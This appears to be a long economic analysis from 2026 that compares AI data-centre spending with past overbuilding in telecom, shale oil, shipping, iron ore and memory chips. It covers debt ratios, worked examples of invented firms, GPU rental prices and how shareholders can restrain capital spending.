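The main AI builders are much richer than Global Crossing was. The four big hyperscalers can pay for most of their construction from cash flow, while many of the new carriers depended on outside money from the start. But telecom companies that could afford to keep investing also cut spending in the bust. Gabriel reports that the regional phone companies, which had near-monopolies on local service, cut their investment budgets sharply when earnings fell. Doms finds large cuts in every part of the industry, including mobile networks.

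Hyperscalers also have much less debt for their size than the carriers had. Global Crossing's debt and preferred shares were almost four times its later annual revenue, while most large hyperscalers owe about 1.3 times their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Amazon sold nearly $50 billion of bonds in March 2026 (Treasury & Risk's *Amazon issuing nearly $50 billion in bonds* (2026)) and another $25 billion in July. Together these sales equal about half of Amazon's yearly operating cash flow, which Fortune's *Amazon's $25 billion surprise bond sale dangled extra yield* (2026) puts at $148.5 billion. Some of the July bonds mature in 40 years, so Amazon will not have to refinance them all in one bad market. Neoclouds and data centre developers are much more like the carriers because they borrow heavily.

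AI capacity does not stand idle as fibre did. Anthropic paid high prices for short-term compute in the third quarter, which it probably wouldn't have done if cheap capacity had been available. Chips make up most of a data centre's cost, so nobody buys large numbers of spare ones the way carriers laid spare fibre. Idle AI chips would be a much worse sign than idle fibre was, particularly because chips lose their value much sooner.

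However, full use today is only weak evidence of full use in 2028. American telecom equipment factories ran at 87 percent of capacity in May 2000, a month before orders peaked, and later fell to about 55 percent. Many of the data centres now under contract have not opened, so nobody can yet know whether customers will fill them. Better chips and more efficient software could also increase supply faster than the builders expect, as better optics did in the telecom boom.

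AI infrastructure suppliers probably depend on fewer customers than telecom carriers did. Carriers sold to millions of households and businesses, although wholesalers such as Global Crossing relied more on other carriers and internet companies. OpenAI and Anthropic alone have promised to pay about $1.6 trillion for compute and infrastructure over the coming years. If either failed, its suppliers would lose a far larger customer than Global Crossing did when Exodus went bankrupt.

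People who think AI is safer than telecom was can point out that customers already pay for it and that the hyperscalers' cloud revenue is growing fast. The telecom carriers, by contrast, built networks for traffic that never arrived, and some traded capacity with each other to inflate their reported sales. Today's largest builders are also profitable enough to survive if some of their AI investments fail. Even a complete loss on one year's data centres would not bankrupt Alphabet or Microsoft.

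AI companies could be more exposed than the telecom carriers were. Demand for internet traffic was also real, and traffic doubled every year, but carriers still went bankrupt because prices fell and they had built for even faster growth. AI companies also need rapid growth to pay for what they have ordered, and lower prices have already reduced Anthropic's revenue. The sums are also larger. Carriers' capital expenditure in 2000 equalled about 1.2 percent of American GDP, while the four hyperscalers' plans for 2026 equal a little over 2 percent. Lucent, Nortel and Cisco had offered customers roughly $14 billion of financing, compared with about $950 billion in the circular AI deals that the IMF examined, though the two totals are not fully comparable.

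The telecom comparison therefore fits the neoclouds, developers and independent laboratories better than the hyperscalers. If the four hyperscalers' capital expenditure fell as steeply as the carriers' did, it would drop from about $730 billion a year to about $296 billion. At their third-quarter rate, they could spend about $626 billion a year without outside money, as long as their income held up. Lenders alone could not force a cut that deep, so the companies' boards would have to choose to spend less than half of what they could afford.

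## Shale oil and gas: how investors ended growth at any cost

American shale companies cut investment twice in ten years, for different reasons. The oil price collapsed in 2014, and they drilled less until it recovered. Later their shareholders stopped rewarding growth, and the companies limited investment even when oil was expensive.

Shale is a dense rock that can hold oil and gas. Producers drill sideways through it and crack it with water and sand at high pressure. *Reserve Base Lending and the Outlook for Shale Oil and Gas Finance* (Azar, 2017) reports that American oil output rose by 74 percent between 2009 and 2015, to 9.4 million barrels a day, and that shale oil provided more than 92 percent of the growth.

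The shale boom lost money for many of the people who funded it. Williams-Derry, Hipple and Sanzillo (2020), in *Shale producers spilled $2.1 billion in red ink last year*, found that 34 producers spent $189 billion more over a decade than they earned from oil and gas, and fell short every year. JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, reports that the consulting firm Deloitte estimated a $300 billion shortfall for a different group of companies.

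Lenders covered much of the gap. Azar finds that 63 North American producers increased their debt from $50 billion to $200 billion between 2005 and 2015, while their yearly interest rose from $4 billion to $10 billion, so their average interest rate fell from about 8 percent to 5 percent. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta also spent more than their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, but have done so for a much shorter time.

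### Drilling to stand still

A shale well produces most of its oil early. Wells in the best areas typically lose more than half of their output in the first year and another 30 percent in the second, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology. Output can fall even faster in part of the Permian Basin, the large oil region of west Texas and New Mexico. A new well there drops from about 730 barrels a day to about 200 after a year, according to *Continued investment is needed to maintain or grow Permian production* by the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group.

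Redbank Oil, an invented producer, drills ten wells a year. Each well yields 100,000 barrels in its first year, then 50,000, 35,000 and 25,000, and then closes. After four years Redbank produces 2.1 million barrels a year. Its existing wells will yield only 1.1 million the year after, so total output depends on how many new wells it drills:

| New wells | Output from new wells | Output from older wells | Total | Change |
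|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 million barrels | 1.1 million | −48% |
| 5 | 0.5 million | 1.1 million | 1.6 million | −24% |
| 10 | 1.0 million | 1.1 million | 2.1 million | none |
| 14 | 1.4 million | 1.1 million | 2.5 million | +19% |

Suppose oil sells for $80 a barrel, running costs are $20 a barrel and each well costs $10 million. Redbank earns $126 million a year before drilling costs. That covers the ten wells needed to keep output steady, but drilling fourteen to grow would cost $140 million, so Redbank would have to borrow $14 million.

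The whole American industry has to keep drilling to sustain production. Oil output from existing wells outside Alaska and Hawaii fell from 11.0 million barrels a day to 6.7 million during 2024, according to *Rapid declines from horizontal wells require more drilling to sustain production* (2025) by the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. Companies opened more than 15,000 new wells that year, adding 4.4 million barrels a day, but nearly all of that replaced what the older wells had lost.

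AI companies have an advantage here because old chips keep working. A hyperscaler that stopped buying chips for a year would keep most of its compute. If Redbank stopped drilling for a year, it would lose almost half of its output and most likely be unable to repay its loans.

### The price fall of 2014 to 2016

In November 2014 OPEC, a group of oil-exporting countries, decided not to cut production although the world had too much oil. The price fell from above $90 a barrel that summer to about $50 by the end of the year and about $30 in early 2016. The table combines Azar's figures with counts of rigs, the machines that drill wells, from EIA's *Wells drilled since start of 2014 provided nearly half of Lower 48* (2016).

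| | Before the fall | During the slump | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price | above $90 (third quarter of 2014) | about $30 (early 2016) | about −67% |
| Rigs drilling for oil | nearly 1,600 (autumn 2014) | 413 (February 2016) | −74% |
| Earnings of 63 producers before interest, tax and depreciation | $160 billion (2014) | $70 billion (2015) | −56% |
| American shale oil output, barrels a day | 4.9 million (2015) | 4.2 million (2016) | −14% |
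| All American oil output, barrels a day | 9.4 million (2015) | 8.9 million (2016) | −5% |

Producers' capital spending fell about as steeply as the oil price. EOG Resources, one of the largest shale companies, cut its capital spending from about $8.3 billion in 2014 to about $2.7 billion in 2016, while its oil output barely changed.

Many smaller companies did not survive the slump. *Reserve-based lending* (Jansen, 2017) reports that more than 90 energy companies, with over $70 billion of debt between them, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. Bond investors had almost stopped lending to the riskier producers. The average yield on those producers' bonds rose from 5 percent in September 2014 to 25 percent in January 2016, well above the 16 percent on CoreWeave's bonds in October 2026.

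The producers' debt had not looked dangerous beforehand. In 2014, Azar's 63 companies had debt, minus cash, of about 1.1 times their yearly earnings, similar to the ratio for most large hyperscalers now. A year later the ratio was about 2.9, mostly because earnings had collapsed. A low ratio is therefore reassuring only if the earnings last. The hyperscalers earn money from several businesses, so such a sudden fall is much less likely for them. Many small shale companies also had far heavier debts than the average.

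### How banks reset loan limits

Small and medium-sized producers relied on bank loans secured on their reserves, the oil and gas they could still profitably extract. Every six months, the bank estimated the present value of the proved reserves, using its own forecast of oil prices. It then lent up to a certain share of that value, with a lower share for riskier reserves. With percentages inside the ranges that Azar gives, and leaving out wells that are drilled but not yet producing, the formula is:

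**loan limit = 98% of the value of producing wells + 55% of the value of proved sites not yet drilled**

Suppose Redbank's producing wells are worth $100 million and its undrilled sites $60 million. It can borrow up to $98 million against the wells and $33 million against the sites, for a limit of $131 million, and it has borrowed $100 million. Then the bank lowers its oil price forecast from $80 to $50 a barrel. With running costs of $20 a barrel, the profit on each barrel halves, so the producing wells are worth $50 million. The undrilled sites are worth nothing, because a new well would no longer earn back its cost. The limit drops to $49 million, and Redbank must repay $51 million, typically within six months.

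In practice, the limits fell later and less sharply than the oil price. In an early review, reported by Gayathri for Reuters, companies with nearly a third of the industry's reserve-based loans lost only 1.4 percent of their credit, when most analysts had expected at least 10 percent. During the boom, banks had assumed lower prices than the market did, and many producers had fixed the price of part of their output in advance by contract. Banks also had reasons to be lenient. A market observer quoted by Gayathri thought that no bank wanted to take over oil fields at $50 a barrel.

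Banks cut shale companies' credit sharply only in spring 2016, almost two years after prices started falling. More than a dozen companies lost a fifth of their available credit within weeks, according to Fortune's *Banks Are Giving Shale Drillers a Painful Credit Squeeze* (2016). Banks cut one producer, Clayton Williams Energy, from a limit of $450 million to $100 million. It borrowed the difference from the investment firm Ares at three times the banks' interest rate. Other companies drew all the credit they could before banks reviewed their limits and kept the cash, in some cases to pay for their own bankruptcies. Banks responded with contract terms that limited how much cash a borrower could hold.

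Neoclouds' loans secured by chips usually have a fixed repayment schedule instead of a borrowing limit that banks reset. If a neocloud keeps its tenant, a fall in chip prices would therefore hurt it only when it needs a new loan.

### Why output fell less than spending

In the main shale regions, the number of rigs fell by 64 percent between October 2014 and December 2015, but output that December was only 8 percent below its March peak. Output held up partly because wells that companies had drilled earlier were still producing. EIA's *Initial production rates in tight oil formations continue to rise* (2016) adds that new wells kept improving, and that companies moved their remaining rigs to the most productive areas. In the Permian Basin, most of the rigs that left were older ones that drilled only vertical wells, and output there did not fall in 2015.

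Drilling also became much cheaper, because the firms that supply rigs, crews and sand had too little work and cut their prices. Azar reports that the average oil price a shale well needed to break even fell from $80 in 2013 to $35 in 2016. Some of that fall came from drillers skipping the poorer sites.

Redbank's accounts show how these effects add up. At $50 a barrel, it earns $63 million a year before drilling. If it pays $30 million to its bank, it has $33 million left for new wells, about a third of the $100 million it spent before. At the old cost of $10 million a well, it could drill only 3.3 wells, and its output would fall by 32 percent. If wells cost $6 million, it can drill 5.5. Oil & Gas Journal's *Mixed evidence from shale well decline rates* found that new wells in 2016 produced 25 percent more in their first four months than 2015 wells did, largely because companies chose better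 sites. If Redbank's 5.5 wells also improve that much, its output falls by only 15 percent.

That is very close to the actual 14 percent fall in shale output, but partly by luck, because the $6 million is an assumption. If Redbank's budget stayed that low, output would keep falling because fewer young wells would be left from the boom.

AI companies could soften a spending cut in similar ways, by paying less for chips and dropping their least promising experiments first. But suppliers can't sell below cost for long, and once a company has dropped its weakest projects, it has to cut better ones.

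### Shareholders ask for cash

Shale growth resumed after the 2014 slump. Oil prices recovered after 2016, investors bought new shares in shale companies, and by late 2018 the number of oil rigs had more than doubled from its February 2016 level. American output reached new records.

However, shareholders had started to ask shale companies to put profit before growth. In September 2017, a dozen large investors met in New York to discuss how to make the companies do this. They wanted what the industry came to call **capital discipline**, which means that a company invests no more than its own cash flow covers and returns any remaining cash to shareholders through dividends and buybacks.

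Investors' targets included executive pay, because many producers paid bonuses for raising output or reserves. Suppose Redbank borrows $100 million and drills wells that earn back only $90 million. The shareholders lose $10 million, but output rises and the chief executive gets a bonus. Basing the bonus on free cash flow instead would remove that reward. By the early 2020s, many companies had reduced or dropped their growth targets and tied more of their bonuses to cash flow and returns on investment.

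The research group IEEFA found that companies started cutting their spending in mid-2018, before the pandemic. Credit was also becoming scarcer. Bloomberg's *Lack of Credit Is Latest Blow to the Struggling Shale Industry* reports that at least six producers lost 10 percent or more of their reserve-based credit in one round of bank reviews. The cash shortfall for the 34 companies that Williams-Derry and colleagues studied fell to $2.1 billion in 2019, compared with an average of about $19 billion a year over the decade.

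Then the pandemic sharply reduced demand for fuel, and in April 2020 the American oil price briefly fell below zero. The 30 producers in IEEFA's sample cut capital expenditure by 41 percent that year, from $48.9 billion to $28.8 billion. Their free cash flow was $1.8 billion, which IEEFA calls the first positive full-year result since the boom began. The Federal Reserve's purchases of corporate bonds helped bond markets reopen within months, but most large producers did not return to rapid growth. In March 2021, with oil at its highest price in more than a year, the chief executive of ConocoPhillips said that most companies would not grow that year, according to PE Media Network.

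The share of operating cash flow that a company reinvests shows how much had changed:

| | Capital expenditure as a share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|
| Devon Energy, 2012 | about 167% |
| IEEFA's 30 producers, 2020 | 94% |
| Devon Energy, 2022 | about 30% |

Devon is only one company, and in those ten years it sold its Canadian business and merged with another producer. It was also among the most restrained spenders in 2022, though other large producers commonly reinvested about half of their cash flow or less.

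Although producers reinvested a low share of their cash flow, their spending rose because cash flow had grown so much. RBN Energy (2026) reports that their capital expenditure rose by 58 percent in 2022 and another 24 percent in 2023, to $64.5 billion. Spending almost doubled in those two years, although higher costs and acquisitions explain part of the increase. Companies kept investing, but shareholders had stopped them from investing everything they earned and borrowing more.

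### Why producers held back in 2022

In March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas asked oil and gas executives why publicly traded companies were not growing faster. Oil cost about $103 a barrel, and the average firm needed only $56 a barrel to drill a new well at a profit.

In the Dallas Fed's *Oil and Gas Expansion Accelerates as Outlooks Improve Significantly* (2022), 59 percent of executives named investors' pressure for capital discipline as the main reason producers were limiting growth. Only 6 percent blamed government regulation (IEEFA 2022). When the bank asked what oil price would bring back growth, 41 percent chose $80 to $99, a range oil had already passed. Another 29 percent said growth did not depend on the price.

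Executives may find it convenient to blame investors, and the question was about public companies, which many of them did not run, so their own plans are better evidence. Small producers are often private, and their median forecast was to raise output by 15 percent in 2022. The median for large producers was only 6 percent, even though they could drill profitably at $49 a barrel and small ones needed $59. This comparison is only suggestive, because small firms can grow quickly from a low base and only 20 large ones answered.

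In a similar survey by the Kansas City Fed, firms also ranked difficulty finding workers and supply problems alongside investor pressure and uncertain prices. These shortages would have slowed growth even if shareholders had wanted more of it. Still, fewer than 600 rigs were drilling for oil in March 2022, compared with nearly 1,600 when oil last cost about as much. Better rigs and longer wells account for some of that difference, but a temporary lack of workers and sand can't explain eight years of change.

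### Another price shock in 2026

In early 2026, war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried a fifth of the world's oil. Oil prices rose by around 50 percent, according to Mining Weekly's *US shale firms unlikely to drill at $100 a barrel*. The Dallas Fed's *Oil and gas activity rises amid elevated uncertainty* (2026) reports that oil cost about $95 in mid-March, yet 69 percent of large producers had not changed the number of wells they planned for the year. Among small producers, 58 percent had raised the number. Only 34 firms answered the question. RBN Energy found that producers' profits doubled in the first quarter while their planned capital spending for 2026 hardly changed. Argus Media expected the extra cash to go into dividends and buybacks.

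Discipline only partly explains why producers waited in 2026. Executives expected oil to fall to $74 by the end of the year, $15 above a large producer's break-even price. In 2022 they had expected $93, which was $44 above break-even. A company that ignored its shareholders might also have waited in 2026, so the 2022 episode is stronger evidence of their influence. Axios' *Why the oil price surge (probably) won't bring a U.S. drilling surge* (2026) gives another reason. Producers had used up many of their drilled but unfinished wells in 2025, so they had fewer that they could bring into production quickly.

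The restraint weakened somewhat as high prices continued. Continental Resources, a large private producer, decided to raise output, and Diamondback, a public one, announced an increase in May (AAPG, 2026). In June, 49 percent of firms said they were spending more than in the previous quarter (Dallas Fed, *Oil and gas expansion gains momentum; outlooks improve but cost pressures grow*, 2026). But about 80 percent of producers had not changed their expectations for the following year's spending. In October, the head of a large Permian producer said that drilling as much as possible would be "economic suicide" (McDonnell, *Trump and an oil shock aren't enough for Texan drillers*, 2026).

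### How far the comparison applies to AI

Shale companies were growing again within about two years of the 2014 fall in oil prices, because their investors still wanted growth. Once shareholders began to reward free cash flow instead, high prices twice failed to bring back the boom. A credit squeeze or a fall in the price of compute could likewise interrupt AI spending for a year or two. But if shareholders decided they wanted free cash flow, spending could stay low for much longer, even if customers were waiting and banks were willing to lend.

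The four big hyperscalers spent about 115 percent of their combined operating cash flow on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026. If they reinvested only half of that cash flow, as many shale producers did in 2022, their spending would drop from about $202 billion a quarter to $88 billion, or roughly $350 billion a year. That would be a deeper cut than losing all outside money would force, and their annual spending would fall below what the whole sector spent in 2025. Shale investors pressed for lower reinvestment only after about a decade of losses and a price crash, so a similar shift in AI would probably take more than one bad quarter.

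AI companies also have stronger reasons to keep growing than oil companies had. Oil is a nearly uniform product with a world price, so a shale producer that holds back can still sell every barrel it produces, while producers that all drill more lower the price for one another. An AI laboratory, by contrast, can lose its customers within months if its model is inferior. This difference is smaller for neoclouds, since one company's Nvidia chip does the same work as another's, and too many new data centres would lower the rent they can all charge.

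Even the largest shale producer pumped only a small share of the world's oil, and none expected to win the whole market, so shareholders could compare the cost of a well with its likely income. By contrast, some AI executives and investors believe that whoever builds the best systems first will earn most of the profits, so they will accept years of losses and consider restraint more dangerous than overspending. Shareholders could lose that belief if, for example, several laboratories kept matching one another's models and prices kept falling.

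The clearest difference between shale and AI is demand. The world's oil consumption grows by about 1 percent a year, while the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew by nearly half in a single quarter. If such growth continues for a few years, spending that looks excessive today may be reasonable. But shale companies' oil output also grew by almost half every year, from 0.5 million barrels a day in 2009 to 4.6 million in May 2015, and they still spent more than they earned in each of those years.

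## Mining, shipping and memory chips: why investment overshoots

Shale companies overspent because their investors rewarded growth, but an industry can also overbuild when every company is only trying to make a profit. When a commodity is scarce, its price rises and many firms start building at once. Their mines, ships or factories take years to finish, so the price stays high and firms keep ordering more. When the new capacity arrives, the price often falls below the cost of building, and firms cut investment so far that another shortage follows. In the simplest model of this cycle, called cobweb theory, producers assume that today's price will last.

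### A fleet with a two-year delay

Ten fictional companies own 100 cargo ships between them. A ship has to earn $20,000 a day to cover its running costs and purchase price. Trade picks up, and the daily rent jumps to $40,000. Each extra ship lowers the rent by $500, so 40 more would bring it back to $20,000. A new ship takes two years to build. Each company orders two ships in any year when the rent is above $20,000. From year 6, ten old ships wear out every year.

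| Year | Ships | Daily rent | Ships ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $40,000 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | $40,000 | 20 |
| 3 | 120 | $30,000 | 20 |
| 4 | 140 | $20,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 160 | $10,000 | 0 |
| 6 | 150 | $15,000 | 0 |
| 7 | 140 | $20,000 | 0 |
| 8 | 130 | $25,000 | 20 |
| 9 | 120 | $30,000 | 20 |

The rent drops by 75 percent even though demand never falls after its first jump. The companies make their mistake in year 3, when the 20 ships under construction are already enough to bring the rent back to normal. Each company sees a rent of $30,000 and calculates that its own two ships will lower it by only $1,000.

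In year 5 the owners keep their ships sailing because $10,000 a day still pays for the crew. The surplus therefore lasts until old ships wear out. The fleet is the right size again in year 7, but nobody has ordered a ship since year 3. Rents rise above normal in year 8, and the next new ships can't arrive before year 10.

### Thirty-five years of ship prices

*Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2013) studies the market for dry-bulk ships, which carry iron ore, coal and grain. The daily rent for a five-year-old ship of a common size rose from $5,325 in 2001 to $61,000 in December 2007, and its price rose from $14 million to $89 million. Orders for new ships grew from less than 10 percent of the existing fleet to more than 75 percent. By 2011, rents and prices were almost back at their 2001 levels.

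The two economists used monthly rents and second-hand prices from 1976 to 2011, collected by the shipbroker Clarkson. For each month, they calculated what an investor would have earned by buying a five-year-old ship, renting it out and selling it one or more years later, compared with holding safe government bonds. They tested whether conditions at the time of purchase predicted that return. If buyers had judged the future correctly and always wanted the same return, those conditions would not have predicted it.

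High earnings predicted poor returns. When a ship's earnings were one standard deviation (a typical swing) above average, the return over the next two years was 16.7 percentage points lower. After unusually heavy ordering of new ships, it was 15.2 points lower. These effects are large, given that the average return was only 6 percent a year above that of government bonds.

Greenwood and Hanson explain the pattern with a model in which shipowners make two mistakes. Owners behaved as if 80 percent of an unusual rise in demand would remain after one year and 64 percent after two, the time it takes to build a ship. In fact, 68 percent remained after one year and 46 percent after two. Owners also foresaw only about half of the ships their rivals would build. The model fits the data only if it includes both mistakes. If owners had expected demand to last but foreseen all the new ships, they would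 not have paid such high prices, because the ships would soon have brought earnings down.

Less worry about risk could explain why investors accept slightly lower returns during booms, but hardly anyone would knowingly accept an expected return of minus 43 percent a year, the lowest of the study's estimates. A better objection is that 35 years contain only a few large cycles, and the detailed records of orders begin in 1996.

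### Iron ore and memory chips

Dry-bulk shipping has hundreds of competing owners. A few large companies dominate the iron ore trade, and three companies make nearly all of the world's DRAM, the main working memory in computers, yet both of these more concentrated industries still overbuilt.

| | Price at its peak | Price at its low | One producer's capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron ore, per tonne | about $190 (early 2011) | under $40 (December 2015) | Rio Tinto: about $17.5 billion (2012), $3.0 billion (2016) |
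| A standard DRAM chip | $4.10 (summer 2021) | $1.30 (September 2023) | Micron: $12.1 billion (fiscal 2022), $7.7 billion (fiscal 2023) |

Mining companies expanded to supply China's construction boom. The 40 largest invested roughly $130 billion a year at the peak around 2012 and about $50 billion in 2016. Rio Tinto cut its investment by 83 percent, yet in 2016 it shipped about a third more iron ore from Western Australia than in 2012, because the mines and railways it had already paid for came into use. By early 2017 the iron ore price had more than doubled from its low. Chinese government stimulus was the main reason, so the rebound is only weak evidence that miners had cut too far.

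The memory cycle was quicker. Chip makers expanded as people bought many computers during the pandemic. Demand for computers and phones dropped in 2022, just as the new capacity arrived. Micron's revenue halved in its 2023 fiscal year, and it lost $5.8 billion. It cut capital expenditure by 36 percent, and its rival SK Hynix cut its own by more than half.

A severe shortage followed. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* estimates that contract prices for two common kinds of memory rose to about four and five times their level of a year earlier by early 2026. Demand from AI was probably the main cause, but the cuts of 2023 had left chip makers with less capacity to meet it. AI servers then became so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned plans for new data centre equipment.

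### Is compute a commodity?

Compute has the features that produce these cycles. Many companies rent out the same types of Nvidia chips, a data centre takes a year or more to build, and owners will keep chips running as long as the rent covers electricity and staff. But chips last about six years and dry-bulk ships last about 25, so a surplus of chips should disappear sooner than a surplus of ships if companies stop adding to it.

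Demand for AI also responds far more to price than demand for dry-bulk shipping does. Dry-bulk customers need to move a certain amount of coal and will not ship much more just because ships are cheap to rent. AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. In November 2026, paid token use rose 79 percent from the previous month while the average price fell 39 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). People quickly find new uses for AI when it gets cheaper, which should help absorb any surplus.

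However, customers' spending grew by only 8 percent that month, compared with 40 percent in October, and data centre owners depend on that spending to repay their lenders. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) quotes an economist at the payments company Ramp, who finds that the businesses using AI most are slowing their spending fastest because they now use cheap models for much of the work. Small models also need much less compute per token, so growth in token use overstates growth in demand for chips.

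### What AI chips rent for

Rents for AI chips fell from 2023 to late 2025 and then rose sharply. The H100, which became widely available in 2023, has the longest record of rents. The B200 is from a newer generation, Blackwell.

| Date | Chip | Rent per chip per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | H100 | over $7.50 | Amazon's list price |
| September 2024 | H100 | $3.06 | Silicon Data index |
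| June 2025 | H100 | $2.36 | Silicon Data index |
| October 2025 | H100 | $1.70 | one-year contracts |
| March 2026 | H100 | $2.35 | one-year contracts |
| October 2026 | H100 | $2.74 | neocloud transactions |
| 30 May 2026 | B200 | $6.11 | Ornn index |
| Early September 2026 | B200 | $6.38 | Ornn index |
| Early December 2026 | B200 | $8.92 | Ornn index |

The 2023 price comes from IntuitionLabs, the Silicon Data figures from Crosley's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (2025), and the one-year contract prices from SemiAnalysis. TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026) gives the May price of the B200, and 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) gives the two later prices.

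The rows are directly comparable only if they cover the same chip and the same kind of price. Crosley reports that H100 rents fell 64 percent from $8, but the index in the same article fell only 23 percent. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that the median advertised price was $3.53, 29 percent above the transaction price in the same week.

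Contracts also vary in length, from hourly rentals to the four- or five-year reservations that AI laboratories often make for enormous clusters. SemiAnalysis notes that providers seldom change their hourly prices, so the share of chips in use is a better guide to demand for hourly rentals. Most rentals are for six months or longer, at privately negotiated prices. A longer contract isn't always cheaper. In April 2026 some companies were paying more than the current hourly rate to secure chips for later, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

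### Surplus or newer chips?

When a better chip comes out, older chips become less attractive and their rents fall, but the new chip's rent holds up. In a surplus, even the newest chips become cheaper.

The oldest chips show the first pattern. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that their median advertised rent fell 40 percent, from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026. This happened even though compute became scarce in 2026. The median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45 over the same period, partly because more powerful chips joined the group.

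Late 2025 looked more like a brief surplus. Tunguz reports that the B200 cost only $0.28 an hour more to rent than the older H200 that November, as large numbers of the new chip arrived. H100 rents had just reached their low. Demand caught up within months, and the price gap between the B200 and H200 widened to $1.80 an hour. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, which they wouldn't have done if newer chips had made the H100 obsolete.

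Chip rents weakened again in November 2026. Parekh reports that the rent for the B300, the newest Nvidia chip in Ornn's index, had fallen 24 percent since mid-October, while rents had fallen 16 percent for the H200 since early November and about 9 percent for the B200. The newest chip's rent fell most, so replacement by better chips can't be the main explanation, although some customers may already have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation, due in 2027.

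SpaceX cut its rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from around $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, about what its largest customers already paid. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), also citing SemiAnalysis, reports that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX offered those chips to new tenants at about $5, below the market rate of $6.53. Elon Musk, its chief executive, replied that only small deployments were getting cheaper and that some tightly connected clusters cost more (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). He has an interest in denying a surplus, but large clusters can do work that scattered chips can't.

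The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". Some of it came from new American rules that stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in Southeast Asia, which freed those chips for other customers. That should lower rents only once. It is more worrying that some start-ups may have rented more servers than they could use, as brokers suggest in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

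Still, rents remain far above the cost of owning the chips. According to 中财网, an owner who rents out a B200 at $8.92 an hour recovers its price in about nine months, which implies a price of roughly $59,000. Spread over four years of constant use, that price comes to $1.67 an hour before electricity, staff and interest. Shipowners in a glut earned much less than their ships cost. Compute was becoming less scarce in late 2026, but its owners were far from earning so little.

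### When the new capacity arrives

The theory predicts the greatest danger for AI when delayed capacity arrives, even if there is no recession. For example, many shipowners ordered ships in 1983 because they expected trade to recover. Trade did recover in 1984, but so many new ships arrived that rents stayed low until mid-1986.

JPMorgan estimated in June 2026 that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. The 2027 shipments would equal 88 percent of the previous two years' total, and newer chips are usually more powerful. Such growth would be disastrous in shipping, where demand grows slowly, but in AI it could match demand. If demand for compute grew by only 50 percent in 2027, however, chip rental prices would probably fall sharply, hurting neoclouds with short contracts first.

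People who doubt a surplus will come argue that permits, power and chip supply have slowed building enough to prevent one. Good evidence supports this up to mid-2026. In the spring, SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, and that advanced chip factories and memory makers could not keep up with orders.

A power shortage limits only how many chips companies can install. 中财网 warns that chip makers may supply more than data centres have room for. Chips already in use would then stay scarce and expensive to rent, while buyers with nowhere to install new ones would cancel orders or pay for equipment that earned nothing. Nvidia and indebted developers would lose, and owners of working data centres would do well.

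Delays can also make the eventual surplus larger, because companies continue to order while delays keep rents high, as the shipowners did in year 3. If many delayed sites then received power in the same year, companies would have to find customers for several years' worth of orders at once.

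## What shareholders can make companies do

Companies that overbuild usually stop when prices collapse. Shareholders can stop them earlier, as shale investors eventually did, but only if managers have a reason to listen. Microsoft's managers have more reason to listen than Meta's, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta.

### Ways to apply pressure

Unhappy shareholders can sell their shares. This takes no cash from the company, but it lowers the share price, so the company has to issue more shares to raise the same amount. Oracle sold $10 billion of new shares on 2 November 2026 at $116 each, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). Five days earlier, its shares had closed at $144.54. At $116, Oracle had to issue 86.2 million shares, 25 percent more than the 69.2 million it would have needed at the earlier price.

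A lower share price also cuts the pay of staff who receive shares. Suppose a company awards an engineer 1,000 shares when they trade at $300. If the price falls to $100, the award is worth $100,000 instead of $300,000. To make up the difference, the company must give the engineer another 2,000 shares or $200,000 in cash that it could have spent on chips.

Shareholders of American companies elect the directors, but they do not vote on the capital budget. Most of their other votes, including those on executive pay, are advisory. Directors can ignore these votes, but they risk losing their seats if they do.

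An investor with a small stake can get someone onto the board if larger shareholders agree. In 2013 Microsoft offered a board seat, without a shareholder vote, to the investment firm ValueAct, which owned less than 1 percent of the company. In 2021 the fund Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil, won three seats after arguing, among other things, that the company invested too much in projects with poor returns. Investors can also start with a public letter, which costs almost nothing and shows the board how many other shareholders agree.

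Shareholders can press for bonuses that depend on free cash flow, as they did at shale companies. This would have little effect on Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, who takes a salary of $1 a year and whose wealth depends on the share price. That wealth fell by more than $70 billion in the year after Facebook changed its name to Meta, according to *Less metaverse and more layoffs* (Botros, 2022).

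### Who holds the votes

| Company | Largest holders of votes | What this blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg, about 61% | Other shareholders can't replace a director or approve a takeover without him |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders, just over half together | The same, as long as the two agree |
| Oracle | Larry Ellison, the founder, a little under 40% | A campaign against him would need nearly all the other voters |
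| Amazon | Jeff Bezos, the founder, about 8% | Very little by itself |
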